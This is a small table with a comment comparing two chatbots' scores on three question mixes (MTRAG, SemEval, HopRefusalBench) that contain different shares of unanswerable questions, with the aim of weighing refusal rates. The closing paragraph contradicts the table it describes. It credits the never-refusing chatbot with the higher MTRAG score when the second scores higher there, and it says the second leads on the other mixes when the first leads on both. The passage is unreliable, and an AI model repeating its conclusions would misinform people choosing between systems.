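| Mix of questions | Unanswerable | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
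|---|---|---|---|
| MTRAG | 7% | 88% | 93% |
| SemEval, reference passages | 23% | 83% | 77% |
| HopRefusalBench | 100% | 60% | 0% |

The chatbot that never refuses scores higher on MTRAG's mix of questions, and the second chatbot scores higher on the other mixes, although neither behaves differently from one mix to the next. A company choosing between them would do better to measure both refusal rates with its own prompt and search results.
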